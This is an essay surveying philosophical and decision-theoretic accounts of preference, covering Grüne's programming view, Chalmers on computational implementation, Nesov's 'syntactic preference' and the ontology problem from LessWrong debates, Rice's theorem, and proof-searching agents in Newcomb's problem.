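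The two-digit program fits this description. When it chooses the 110 km route, currents in the chip switch on the light for that route, or the clerk's hand writes down the letter A. The chip and the clerk both compare the last two digits. This comparison doesn't push any current or pencil, but it ensures that something in each of them will lead to the longer route, and it would have led to the shorter one if the lengths had been 170 and 110 km. A list of the currents explains only what happened in the chip.

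A reductionist could answer that the preference is the disjunction of all the physical properties that realise it, meaning the property of having at least one of them. Grüne objects that a list of these properties is never complete, because there may always be more realisers than anyone has discovered. This shows that nobody can write out the full list, but perhaps not that the disjunction doesn't exist. The stronger reason for keeping the preference in the explanation is that it identifies what the realisers have in common.

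If preferences were not causally relevant, it would be hard to say which of a person's preferences he acted on. In Grüne's example, Hans visits his grandmother. He loves her money, and he is also fond of her. Either reason would make the visit sensible, but he may have gone for only one of them. On the programming account, he acted on whichever of the two preferences led to the visit.

Grüne restricts his account to explaining and predicting behaviour, and thinks that other uses of "preference" may need other theories. Nesov's use is one of these, because he needs a standard for judging a system's actions as better or worse. A property that explains why the system took the 110 km route isn't obviously a standard by which it should have taken the other route.

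### The triviality objection

All this assumes there is a fact about which steps a physical system carries out. In an appendix to a 1988 book, Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for moving from one to the next).

David Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) reconstructs the proof using an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Because of radiation and other influences from its surroundings, the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice. The states it passes through in the first minute are labelled s₁, those in the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. Condition a is being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and condition b is being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. If a stands for A and b for B, the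 rock has gone through ABABABA, just as the automaton would. The method works for any automaton without inputs. John Searle made a similar claim about his wall, which on a suitable interpretation would be running the word processor Wordstar.

If this were enough for carrying out a program's steps, the rock would be equivalent to both the two-digit program and the rebate program, so the two programs would be equivalent to each other. The same would be true of every other pair of programs, and the invariance condition would allow only one preference to exist.

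Putnam's method shows only that b followed a in a single run. Chalmers replies that an implementation must also get the counterfactual transitions right. If the system were in a state that stands for A, it would have to move to one that stands for B, however it had got there. The rock fails this test, since slightly different surroundings could have sent it into some other state. An automaton may also have rules that a particular run never uses, such as one that leads from C to D, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that a and b are artificial groupings, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule them out.

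Chalmers then shows that this requirement is weaker than it looks. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. This system satisfies all the counterfactuals for any automaton without inputs, if we map the combinations of clock and dial readings to the automaton's states in the right way. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, and turns to automata that respond to inputs.

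Even these conditions are not enough to distinguish systems that work differently inside. Chalmers compares a device that outputs zero for every number with one that calculates whether the number is prime before outputting zero. The two have the same strategy but plainly differ inside. Yet if the simple device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it satisfies the definition for implementing the prime tester. Each possible record determines which state the prime tester would be in after those inputs, so the record can stand for that state.

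Chalmers traces the problem to treating each internal state as a single item without parts. In his revised account, a state is a list of components, like the squares on a chessboard, and each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must also interact correctly in every combination, including ones that never occur. A system could still falsely qualify by recording everything in every part, but with three parts it would triple in size at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. He grants that such a system is logically possible and that his account needs a further condition to exclude it.

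The demand for separate regions may also be too strict. Chalmers notes that a computer with virtual memory can keep the same data in different places at different times. A brain emulation on an ordinary computer could have the same problem, since its neurons might have no fixed locations. He suggests that one could first describe the steps of the computer as a whole, then define mathematically how the emulated steps arise from them.

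In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) answers Chalmers by defending a weaker result than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running its program. Chalmers accepts something similar about single runs, so they disagree over whether unused transitions matter. It is fair to ask how they could matter to conscious experience, since it seems odd that cutting an unused connection should change what someone feels. But preferring tea to coffee is partly a matter of what one would do if offered both, so an account of preference can hardly leave counterfactuals out.

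### What the reply leaves open

Chalmers's reply deals with the rock, but it doesn't settle which level of description to use. He accepts that most physical systems implement more than one automaton. A computer can run several programs at once, or run one program by means of another, and a brain probably implements many automata at different levels of detail. Each of these descriptions is objectively true or false of the system, but which one we use may depend on our purposes. Oron Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers suggests ascribing mental properties to a system together with an automaton, and preferences could be ascribed the same way. But we would then have to say which automaton's standard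 "by its own standard" refers to.

One possible rule for fixing the level is to ignore any structure that a system doesn't need to produce its outputs. Chalmers shows that, under this rule, systems with the same strategy must have the same mental properties. By a standard theorem, any two finite automata with the same outputs for the same inputs implement a common, simpler automaton that also has those outputs. Under the rule, everything else about them is irrelevant detail. He concludes that functionalists who want to avoid this result must reject either the rule or the idea that automata of this simple kind are the basis of the mind.

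The rule removes the difference between the route programs. After the rebate program has added up the first route, totals of 110 and 10 lead to the same choice whatever the second route is. The simpler automaton therefore represents both totals as one state, and the description no longer includes the route's true length.

Choosing the finest possible level would avoid this, but even a change of chip could then alter a preference. A more promising rule would be to choose a level that includes whatever quantity the system uses to compare its options. The rebate program, however, calculates both the total length of each route and its score after the rebate, and compares only the scores. The program is equivalent to the two-digit program if the description covers only scores, but not if it includes the totals. Both descriptions pass Chalmers's test, so we can't use it to decide whether the invariance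 condition requires the two programs to have the same preference.

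## Preference as an ordering of strategies

Choosing a level of description would settle when two systems must have the same preference, but not what sort of thing a preference is. If Pref(s) = f(Beh(s)), the values of f might be rankings of outcomes, rankings of single actions, or something else. On LessWrong in the spring of 2010, Nesov described a "syntactic preference" as an ordering of the agent's own possible strategies, from better to worse, without reference to anything outside the agent.

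Stating a preference about gardens requires a description of the world that includes gardens, and such descriptions sometimes turn out to be wrong. This is a reason to define preference as an ordering of strategies, even though that definition seems wrong, since people care about their children and their gardens and hardly ever about their own outputs.

### The ontology problem

LessWrong's contributors used "ontology" to mean an agent's account of what kinds of things exist. Suppose a man's utility function scores each outcome by the number of saved souls in it. If he becomes convinced that there are no souls, every outcome scores 0, and the function gives him no reason to prefer one action to another. In practice he would probably go on caring about people in some revised way, but the utility function doesn't specify which way. A machine that had only the utility function would be unable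 to choose between actions, or would start counting something else as a soul.

Nesov and others called this the ontology problem. One commenter thought it was most serious for preferences about souls and about one's own future experience. A woman who wants to enjoy herself tomorrow assumes that exactly one person tomorrow will be her. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, she will have many successors, some happier than others, and she would have to decide what her wish had meant. A second commenter had suggested that people or an AI might only need to translate their preferences into some well-defined form once. The first replied that this depended on what the world was like, and that there might be a series of such shocks.

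In the thread on pseudofriendliness, a commenter called whpearson challenged Nesov with a similar case, asking whether a religious believer with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later. If not, whpearson argued, a fixed preference would be bad to have. whpearson also doubted that anyone could have a fixed preference without a fixed ontology, and thought that humanity had gained much of its control over the world by revising its ontology.

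Nesov answered that a person's preference is what he would want on reflection, given unlimited computing power, rather than what he currently believes he wants. The believer can therefore change his mind about souls and cryonics while his preference stays the same. But Nesov still needed a way to state that preference that would make sense after the believer stopped believing in souls.

### Leaving the world out

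Nesov's proposal starts with an agent that is a program running on an ordinary computer. Let S be the set of all its mathematically possible strategies, including those that nobody could ever arrange to observe. A syntactic preference is an ordering of S, in which s > t means s is better than t by the agent's own standard. Nesov called the approach "ontological boxing" because it sets aside all unknown physics, including any physics that no computer could simulate.

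The ordering stays the same when the agent's ontology changes because strategies cover every history, including those in which the agent learns that it was wrong about the world. One of the believer's strategies is to sign up for cryonics if he finds good evidence against souls, and another is to refuse whatever he reads. His preference already ranks these two strategies. When he finds the evidence, his beliefs change and he acts on a part of his strategy that he hadn't needed before, but nobody has to translate the ordering into new terms.

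This makes the ordering enormous. An agent that receives one binary input in each of ten rounds, and gives one binary output each time, has 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 histories to respond to, and so 2²⁰⁴⁶ strategies, a number with 616 digits. Nobody could write out a ranking of them, so in practice the preference has to be a rule that generates the ranking. Nesov's description allows for this. He said that a syntactic preference is something from which one can compute a strategy, and that more computation yields better strategies.

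The proposal also needs a sharp boundary between the agent and everything else, since its inputs and outputs are otherwise unclear. For people this boundary is hard to draw. A woman who keeps her appointments in a diary does some of her remembering outside her head. Reading the diary is an internal step if the diary is part of the agent and an input if it isn't, and the set of possible strategies differs between the two cases. Nesov recognised this difficulty and also noted that thought in a brain depends on small physical events which have nothing to do with the thinking. He concluded that a brain would not do as the boxed agent, but that a simulated spaceship would. The boundary would then run around the ship, and the preference would concern what should happen on board in each state of the ship. This makes the boundary exact, but the preference is now the ship's, which need not be that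 of any one passenger.

### A preference over four strategies

The smallest interesting case has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and two possible outputs, also 0 and 1. The agent receives one input and gives one output. It has four possible strategies, and each can be written as two digits, the reply to input 0 followed by the reply to input 1. Strategy 01 repeats the input, 10 reverses it, and 00 and 11 ignore it. Suppose the agent's preference is

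01 > 11 > 00 > 10.

This is a complete syntactic preference. It ranks everything the agent could do, and nobody could tell from it what the agent is for.

Nesov's second step is to give the ordering an interpretation. He borrowed the idea from logic, where a formula is only a string of symbols until someone specifies a structure for it to describe. Here the structures are world programs. A world program simulates a world containing the agent. It gives the agent an input, receives the output, and computes the result. Each strategy therefore leads to one outcome in each world program, and the ordering of strategies becomes an ordering of these sets of outcomes.

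One example has just two world programs. In the clear world, the sky is bright, the agent receives input 0 and no rain falls. In the rainy world, the sky is dark, the agent receives input 1 and it rains. The agent outputs 1 to take an umbrella and 0 to leave it at home.

| Strategy, best first | Outcome in the clear world | Outcome in the rainy world |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | Dry, hands free | Dry, carrying an umbrella |
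| 11 | Dry, carrying an umbrella | Dry, carrying an umbrella |
| 00 | Dry, hands free | Soaked |
| 10 | Dry, carrying an umbrella | Soaked |

The ordering now makes sense as the preference of someone who wants her hands free but cares more about staying dry. The same ordering of the four strategies would make just as much sense with other world programs. If input 1 means that a reservoir is nearly full and output 1 opens the drain, the best strategy saves water in a dry season and prevents a flood in a wet one, and the worst wastes the water and lets the flood happen.

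An expected-utility maximiser's prior and utility function both go into such an ordering. Give 10 to being dry with free hands, 8 to carrying an umbrella and 0 to getting soaked, as in the earlier umbrella example, and let w be the weight of the clear world. The strategies then score as follows:

- 01: 10w + 8(1 − w) = 8 + 2w
- 11: 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8
- 00: 10w
- 10: 8w

With w = 0.5 the scores are 9, 8, 5 and 4, which gives the ordering above. With w = 0.9 they are 9.8, 8, 9 and 7.2, so 00 moves ahead of 11. Given these utilities, the ordering above holds for any w between 0 and 0.8, so it sets a lower limit on the probability of rain but doesn't determine the exact value.

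Nesov wanted to use all possible world programs, not just two. He saw it as an advantage that nobody would then have to say which one was the real world, or whether any of them had all its features. In a separate discussion, another commenter objected that people surely care about what actually exists, and would be foolish to run their lives for the benefit of Tolkien's Middle-earth. Nesov replied that people do care about Middle-earth to some tiny extent, even though it doesn't exist. The commenter argued that evolution had shaped our ideas about decisions in a setting with one clear reality, so there was no reason to expect a unique way of extending human goals to every mathematical possibility. Small differences in framing, the commenter said, might then lead people to act in completely different ways.

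The umbrella case suggests that part of this dispute does not affect the ordering. The scores are the same whether w is read as the probability that the clear world is the real one or as how much the agent cares about what happens in it. But the commenter's worry about framing remains, because someone has to assign the weights, and there are far more possible world programs than anyone has opinions about. Nesov later came to think that programs were too narrow a class, since an agent may care about mathematical structures that no world program contains, and he moved to interpretations in formal logic.

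### When two agents share a preference

In the exchange with whpearson, Nesov offered a rough test, which was that two agents have the same preference if they agree on what should be done or thought in each epistemic state. An epistemic state ordinarily means what someone knows or believes, and whpearson asked whether it included an agent's knowledge of its own goals. Nesov said it did, and that everything an agent is as a mind counts as its epistemic state.

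whpearson objected to this answer using the example of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that wants nothing except as many paperclips as possible. If he had the maximiser's mind, he would want to make paperclips too, and if the maximiser had his mind, it would want what he wants. The two would therefore act alike in every state, as would any other pair of agents, so by Nesov's test all agents would have the same preference.

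Nesov replied that the technical statement needed work but that the idea should be clear: whpearson and the maximiser disagree about what the maximiser should do in a given state of the maximiser. To see how this meets the objection, write D_A(x) for what should be done in state x by agent A's standard. The test is then that A and B share a preference if and only if

D_A(x) = D_B(x) for every state x.

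whpearson had taken D_A(x) to be what A would do if A were in state x. Since x includes the whole mind, nothing of A is left to make a difference, and D_A(x) is bound to equal D_B(x). On Nesov's reading, A stays as it is and judges a mind in state x. Suppose the maximiser has a tonne of steel, from which it could make either paperclips or hospital beds. By its own standard it should make paperclips, and by whpearson's it should make beds, although whpearson in its exact state would make paperclips. People make such judgements all the time. A teetotaller can think that a drunk man should stop drinking, and also admit that in the man's exact condition he would order another.

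whpearson had in fact proposed something similar a few comments earlier, a formula on which A and B share a preference if they agree on what every third agent C should do. Nesov's first response was that it should be more like comparing what A thinks A should do with what B thinks B should do. Taken as a comparison of two agents in their own situations, that would be a poor test, since two people with the same preference should do different things if only one of them is out in the rain. After the paperclip objection, whpearson suggested letting C stand for the maximiser's different states, and Nesov agreed that this would work as an informal explanation.

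The repaired test can't be used to find out what D_A is, because applying it requires already knowing what A's standard recommends for minds quite unlike A. It defines what it is for two preferences to be the same, but doesn't explain how an agent comes to have one. Nesov thought that checking whether two agents share a preference would in general be uncomputable, meaning that no program could give the right answer in every case, much as no program can determine for every pair of programs whether they have the same outputs. One can know the answer in special cases, such as when one agent is an exact copy of the other.

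whpearson also worried that people with a crude ontology would be judging what people with an accurate one ought to do. Nesov answered that there is no difference of ontology between programs, which work only with their own computations. This follows if the agents' preferences are already syntactic. It gives less comfort about the believer, whose opinions on what a physicist should do may well depend on souls. For him the answer relies on the earlier idea that his preference is what he would want on unlimited reflection.

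This test does not determine the full ordering of strategies, because stating what should be done in every state identifies only the best one. Suppose a second agent in the umbrella case has the preference 01 > 00 > 11 > 10. It agrees with the first that the right reply to 0 is 0 and the right reply to 1 is 1, so the two pass the test. But their preferences differ, because the first would rather always carry an umbrella than never carry one, and the second would rather never carry one.

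Nesov seems not to have chosen firmly between the two versions. He defined syntactic preference as an ordering, but when a commenter summarized his view as saying that a preference is a map from inputs to outputs, he agreed and suggested only that "strategy" was the more usual word. The ordering is more useful because a machine too slow to compute the best strategy needs a way to choose among the others. Nesov's remark that more computation yields better strategies also makes sense only if some of these other strategies are better than others.

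The mention of what should be *thought* is another difference, because the ordering covers only what an outsider could observe. Counting thoughts as outputs would remove this difference, but then two ways of reaching the same answer would be two different strategies.

### Why one strategy is not enough

An agent has only one strategy, but its preference ranks all of them. In the umbrella case there are 4! = 24 ways of ranking the four strategies without ties. Suppose the agent never takes an umbrella, so its strategy is 00. That strategy comes first in 6 of the 24 rankings. If the agent's preference is one of those, it is doing as well as it can by its own standard. In the other 18, some other strategy would be better. If we knew only that the agent's strategy was 00, we could not tell which of the 24 rankings was its preference. Even if we assumed that agents always do what is best by their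 own standard, six rankings would remain possible.

Nesov's view therefore depends on distinguishing a finished preference, which refers only to strategies, from the process of working it out, which may require looking inside the agent. In the earlier formula, f takes a program with its internal steps and returns an ordering of strategies that doesn't include those steps.

Nesov usually presented the need to look inside an agent as a suspicion, but at one point he stated flatly that an agent's strategy doesn't define its preference. So he denied that behaviour determines preference, if "behaviour" means outputs alone. This is easy to misunderstand because the preference itself is stated entirely in terms of outward behaviour. The commenter who called preference a map from inputs to outputs had first supposed that Nesov meant to copy a person's strategy, a mistake Nesov had encouraged by writing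 about representing a preference in terms of inputs and outputs.

### What the ordering was for

Nesov used syntactic preference to state what a designer should transfer from people to an AI. A machine with the same syntactic preference as a person would aim at the actions she would want to take, and nobody would have to describe the world in which they took place. It would look for strategies that are better by her standard than those she can find herself, rather than copy what she does. Nesov gave this answer when Wei Dai, another contributor who worked on decision theory, asked what anyone would gain from a machine that merely simulated people.

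Nesov also wanted to stop preferences from drifting. Over generations, people's values might change into ones their ancestors would have hated, and later changes might go further. A machine that held the original preference fixed would keep working on the same problem, even if solving it took forever. It would also defend that preference against rivals, including machines with other preferences and a future humanity whose values had drifted. Many people would not welcome a machine that opposed future humanity. rwallace, who had argued with Nesov about compilers, said in the same thread that people often change their preferences in response to experience and argument, and even seek out experiences that will change them. Nesov would presumably count some of these changes as people learning what their preference had been all along.

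A person's ordering of strategies doesn't by itself carry over to a machine, because the two have different strategies to rank. A person's outputs are movements and speech, while a machine might control a power station. Under the interpretation, once we know how the person ranks sets of outcomes, we can rank a machine's strategies by the outcomes they lead to. But her ordering covers only the outcomes that she could bring about. In the umbrella case there are three possible outcomes in each of two worlds, which makes nine pairs, and her four strategies produce only four of them. A machine that could put a roof over the street would keep her dry with her hands free in both worlds. She would surely like that best, but the pair isn't in her ordering. The utilities of 10, 8 and 0 would settle where it ranks, since they give it a score of 10 whatever w is, and none of her strategies scores higher.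 But those utilities are extra information that the ordering of her four strategies doesn't contain.

The gap might be narrower with a richer set of inputs and outputs. For example, people can speak, so one of a person's strategies may be to ask for a roof when someone offers her one. Her ordering would then rank that strategy against refusing the offer.

### Preferences that depend on the nature of reality

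Wei Dai thought the approach was worth exploring but saw two major problems. One was how to separate true preferences from the effects of errors and limited computing power. The other was that his preferences seemed to depend on the ultimate nature of reality. At the time he thought reality was simply all possible mathematical structures, but he wasn't sure exactly what that meant, and he couldn't know his preferences until he had settled it. It was unclear to him what would happen if someone tried to extract his preferences before then.

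Nesov answered with a principle for designing Friendly AI, "be lazy!" If people would want to solve a problem, the designers should, where possible, leave it to the machine instead of trying to solve it first. Wei Dai wants to know what reality is, so a machine with his preference would look into the question in the same sense as he would. The designers would not need to know the answer or understand the question.

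They would still need an exact definition of Wei Dai's preference. Nesov replied that a process of discovery can provide one. Wei Dai may know how he would find out what he prefers, and then his preference is whatever that process would arrive at. Nobody has to run the process in advance. In the same way, "the smallest prime number above a million" defines a number exactly, although most readers couldn't say at once that it is 1,000,003.

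This removes the difficulty as Wei Dai first stated it, because a preference can depend on an unsolved question and still be well defined. But it assumes that there is only one process. The rule for finding the prime gives the same result whoever follows it, whereas someone who thinks for years about the nature of reality may reach different conclusions depending on whom he talks to first. If he has no settled view about which conversations would improve his judgement and which would merely sway it, "what he would conclude" might refer to several different conclusions. Nesov could say that the person's preference also ranks the conversations, so the right process is the one that person would endorse. That may be true, but it uses the preference to choose the process that was meant to define it.

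### The missing method of extraction

Whether the definition comes from a process or a formula, someone must extract it from an actual person. Nesov admitted that he had never described how to do this, and his critics in the discussion raised the point several times. One asked whether there was even an outline of an analysis that would derive an agent's syntactic preference from its program and, if not, why this should be easier than writing down what we want from the world in ordinary terms. Nesov said that he had some ideas but that they were too vague to share usefully.

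A commenter in another discussion imagined that we had a file recording the state and connections of every neuron in someone's brain, and a simulator that could accurately predict what the brain would do given any sensory input. The commenter asked how we would turn these into a utility function, and the same question applies to an ordering of strategies. The simulator would give us the person's strategy, which isn't enough on Nesov's view, and the file would give us her internal processes, but we would still have no rule for deriving a ranking from them.

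The critic who had asked for an outline suggested two other ways of dealing with the ontology problem. One was to find out how people carry their preferences over from one ontology to another and program that into the machine. The other was to work out the correct ontology and translate human preferences into it. Nesov accepted that either was conceivable. He had called the ontology problem a show-stopper, meaning only that it had to be solved somehow. He claimed that his own approach had the advantage of starting from programs and strategies, which are well-understood mathematical objects, while nobody yet knew what the phrase "all mathematical structures" covered. He conceded that it was unclear what to do after that first step.

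He was more confident that people could not write out their preference by hand. He relied on a thesis popular on LessWrong, that human values are complex and that leaving out a part of them could ruin the result. The critic agreed that a full statement of human preference would contain a great deal of information but didn't think this meant we need one. He imagined someone who has all the usual human values but would give up all his other goals to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. That person could get what he wanted by building a machine with that one simple value, and the critic asked how we know that we aren't like this person.

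Nesov replied by asking how anyone could know that a particular simplified definition was any good, since they would have to compare it with the full preference, which nobody has. He concluded that automated extraction was the only way to succeed and know it. This is a good argument against trusting a short list of values, but it also applies to extraction. If a program examined a brain and printed out an ordering of strategies, we couldn't check that ordering against the full preference either. We would need independent reasons to think the method worked, and the argument gives none. Nesov didn't claim to have any. He said he wasn't confident his research would lead anywhere, but that it was the best approach he knew of.

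## How a preference can be fixed and still unknown

Nobody can write out a person's full preference, but Nesov held that it is still definite. Another LessWrong contributor had asked why there couldn't be an agent whose preferences were completely specified and never changed. Nesov thought there could, but that such an agent might never know everything about its own preference. He compared preferences to computer programs. A program's source code determines whether the program eventually halts or runs forever, but someone who has all the code and runs it unchanged for years may still not know which.

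Logical uncertainty means not knowing what follows from a definition one already has in full. For example, someone looking for the smallest prime number above a million has all the information they need and only has to work out the answer, unlike someone wondering whether it will rain, who lacks information that a forecast could help provide.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

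Even a very simple preference can be fixed and still unknown. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and by its standard pressing the left one is better if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and pressing the right one is better otherwise. That specifies the preference completely, but nobody knows which button is better by this standard, because mathematicians have been unable to settle the question since 1742. A program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first exception, so the right button is better if and only if that program halts. Running the program for long enough would reveal an exception if there is one, but could never show that there is none.

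Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends Turing's result from halting to nearly everything about a program's strategy. Take any property of strategies, such as carrying an umbrella whenever the sky is dark. The property is non-trivial if some programs' strategies have it and others' don't. According to the theorem, no program can tell, for every program p, whether the strategy of p has a given non-trivial property. (A strategy may have gaps here, because a program may run for ever on some inputs without giving an output.)

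The proof reduces the question to whether a program halts. A program that never gives any output has an empty strategy. Suppose the empty strategy lacks the property, as it does in the umbrella case, and let r be a program whose strategy has it. For any program p, we can build a program q that runs p and then, if p halts, does whatever r would do. If p halts, q has the same strategy as r, and so has the property. If p never halts, q never gives an output, and so lacks the property. We could therefore use a general test for the property to decide whether p halts, which no program can do for every p. If the empty strategy has the property instead, the same argument works for the opposite property.

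Rice's theorem applies directly to Thornley's definition, on which an agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time. That is a non-trivial property of a strategy, so no general procedure can find such preferences in arbitrary code. On Nesov's view, two programs with the same strategy may differ in preference. The theorem covers only properties that programs with the same strategy share, so it doesn't apply directly to preference in his sense. It does apply once someone has extracted a preference as a program that computes the best strategy. No general method can then determine what that strategy is like, for example whether it includes signing up for cryonics.

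Many questions about particular programs can still be answered. The two-digit route program clearly halts, and a computer could test it on all 100 million offers that a table of its answers would cover. Those tests would answer any question about the program's strategy over that range. Nesov allowed that someone might be lucky with a particular program.

A machine with limited memory has a limited number of states, so in principle we could run it until it either halted or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself for ever. But 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. People and real computers are finite too, so Turing's theorem doesn't strictly prevent anyone from working out their preferences, but the amount of computation required does.

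The contributor who had questioned Nesov suggested that designers could choose preferences simple enough to reason about. Nesov had already granted something similar, that fully rational agents might exist, but not if their preferences were as powerful as human ones may well be. Designers can give a thermostat a simple preference, but a machine meant to share human preference has to take that preference as it is.

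### Defining utility without computing it

One way to settle a particular case is to find a proof. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, built on an idea of Nesov's to describe an agent that decides by searching for proofs. The agent and its world are both deterministic programs. The world program runs the agent program and outputs a utility, and the agent has the code of both. The agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent's output is X, the world's output is Y". It then outputs the X that goes with the highest Y it has found.

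Nesov developed this in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), and a month later he restated it in formal logic. His version uses the following notions:

- The agent's theory, S, is a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them. It has to be strong enough to reason about programs. The usual axioms of arithmetic or set theory would do.
- A is a constant that stands for the action the agent actually takes. The axioms that define it come from the agent's program.
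- U is a constant that stands for the actual utility, meaning the utility of what actually happens.
- The preference is the set of axioms that defines U.
- A moral argument is a provable conditional [A = X ⇒ U = Y], where X is a possible action and Y a possible utility.

A preference in this sense defines a single number, whereas a syntactic preference orders strategies. One commenter thought that a function would capture the notion better, since many programs can compute the same function. Nesov disagreed because he thought that only how the program defines the number matters. Suppose one preference defines U as 1,000,000 whatever the agent does, and another defines it in a way that depends on the action but also happens to come out at 1,000,000. Only the second definition gives the agent a reason to prefer one action to another.

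The commenter also pointed out that an agent with limited resources may be able to prove things about one program that it can't prove about another, even if both give the same utility for every action. Two agents might then act differently only because the same utilities were written down in two ways. Nesov explains why the number alone isn't enough, but he leaves open whether two equivalent definitions amount to one preference, much as his claim about behaviour left open which differences between programs are mere implementation.

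Nesov added that a formal agent can learn more about its preference only by resolving logical uncertainty. Its observations affect how its plans turn out, but not the standard it uses to judge them.

### Newcomb's problem

Slepnev and Nesov both used Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, as their example. An agent can take box 2 alone, or take both box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains 1,000. A predictor has put 1,000,000 in box 2 if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In Slepnev's program the predictor simply runs the agent's code, so its prediction is always right. Write A = 1 for taking only box 2, and A = 2 for taking both. The preference then consists of these definitions:

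- box 1 = 1,000
- box 2 = 1,000,000 if A = 1, and 0 if A = 2
- U = box 2 if A = 1, and box 1 + box 2 if A = 2

The agent reasons as follows.

1. If A = 1, box 2 contains 1,000,000, and U is equal to that. This proves [A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000].
2. If A = 2, box 2 contains 0, and U is 1,000 + 0. This proves [A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000].
3. Since 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, the agent outputs 1.
4. This output makes A = 1 true, so U = 1,000,000.

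The agent knew neither A nor U before it acted. It proved both conditionals from the definition of U, without examining its own code. A = 1 already followed from the agent's theory, because the agent's program is deterministic and the theory is strong enough to trace its every step. But the agent can prove only some of the theory's consequences before it has to act. Nesov observed that statements about the agent's own decision are unusual because the agent usually can't infer whether they are true but can make them true.

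The agent also starts without a function from actions to utilities. Nesov defined a utility function as a function F for which the agent can prove both that F(A) = U and what value F(X) has for each possible action X. In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. Two such functions can't differ on a possible action X, because A = X would then imply two different values of U. Decision theorists usually take a utility function as given, but this agent has to work it out from its preference. Its preference can therefore be completely definite while it doesn't yet know its own utility function.

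Working it out can be difficult. In a variant in *Controlling Constant Programs*, the predictor runs a different program that always has the same output as the agent's. An agent that looked only for explicit copies of its own code would treat the contents of box 2 as a fixed amount b, compare b with b + 1,000, take both boxes, and get 1,000. To get the million, it has to prove that the two programs have the same output. *abstract open problems* describes the same two results for a similar program, and asks what procedure an algorithm should use to find out which variables it controls. No program can tell for every pair of programs whether they have the same output, so the agent again has to find a proof for the particular pair.

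### Proving one's own action too early

In standard logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. This causes trouble if the agent finds out what it will do before it has finished deciding. Suppose it proved A = 2. It could then prove [A = 1 ⇒ U = 0], because A = 1 would contradict that. If it stopped there, it would compare 0 with 1,000 and take both boxes, which would make A = 1 false and the misleading conditional true. The agent would have made no mistake in logic, but it would be 999,000 worse off than if it had taken one box.

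Nesov argued that a consistent agent can't prove A = 2 while it still has time to act on what follows from it. From A = 2, the agent could just as easily prove [A = 1 ⇒ U = 100,000,000]. Since that utility beats every other, the agent would output 1. Its theory can prove this output by tracing the program's steps, so the theory would prove both A = 1 and A = 2, which is a contradiction. Slepnev gave much the same argument. The argument depends on the agent continuing to search, and Nesov didn't formalise the condition that it "isn't out of time". He listed this first among the problems he left open.

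*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows how an agent can come to grief. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a theory of Wei Dai's on which Nesov and Slepnev were building.) The agent in this example receives a proof from a searcher. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it works the problem out for itself. A malicious searcher can mislead it without ever giving it an invalid proof. In Newcomb's problem, the searcher might look for a proof of

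P: [A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000] and [A = 1 ⇒ U = 0].

If there is a proof of P, the searcher returns it and the agent takes both boxes. Then A = 1 is false, and both parts of P are true. The agent's theory is strong enough to prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a theory of this sort that proves this about a statement also proves the statement. So there is a proof of P, and the agent takes both boxes. Benson-Tilsen (2014) later proved results about how proof-searching agents behave when they have too much self-knowledge.

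Slepnev had already described a way to prevent such proofs in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), crediting the basic idea to Nesov and himself. His agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can correctly determine whether any program halts, and therefore whether S proves a given statement. If S proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent immediately takes it. Otherwise, for each action a, it finds a utility u such that S proves [A = a ⇒ U = u], and takes the action with the highest u.

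Suppose that in Newcomb's problem S proved both [A = 1 ⇒ U = 42] and [A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000]. Since U can't have two values, S would also prove A ≠ 1. The agent would then take only box 2, and S would have proved a falsehood. If S proves only truths, this can't happen, so the agent finds only the right conditionals and takes only box 2.

Like Turing's program D, this agent does the opposite of what someone else's method shows it will do. S can't prove A = 1 in advance, because it would then also prove A ≠ 2 and the agent would take both boxes. The agent's ignorance of its own action is part of the design. But no real computer has a halting oracle, so a real agent has to stop its search at some limit. Slepnev conceded that the limit in his earlier version was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the world program.

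It is also unclear what a conditional about an action means if the agent doesn't take that action. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world that gives 1,000 if A = 1 and 5 if A = 2. The agent relies on probability estimates instead of proofs, and it assigns 99 per cent probability to both [A = 1 ⇒ U = 1] and [A = 2 ⇒ U = 5]. It chooses 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, though the agent could have had 1,000. So scoring the estimates by how little probability they give to falsehoods isn't enough. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for agents that are part of their own environment needs an account of such logically impossible suppositions. Proof search is one of the two approaches they discuss.

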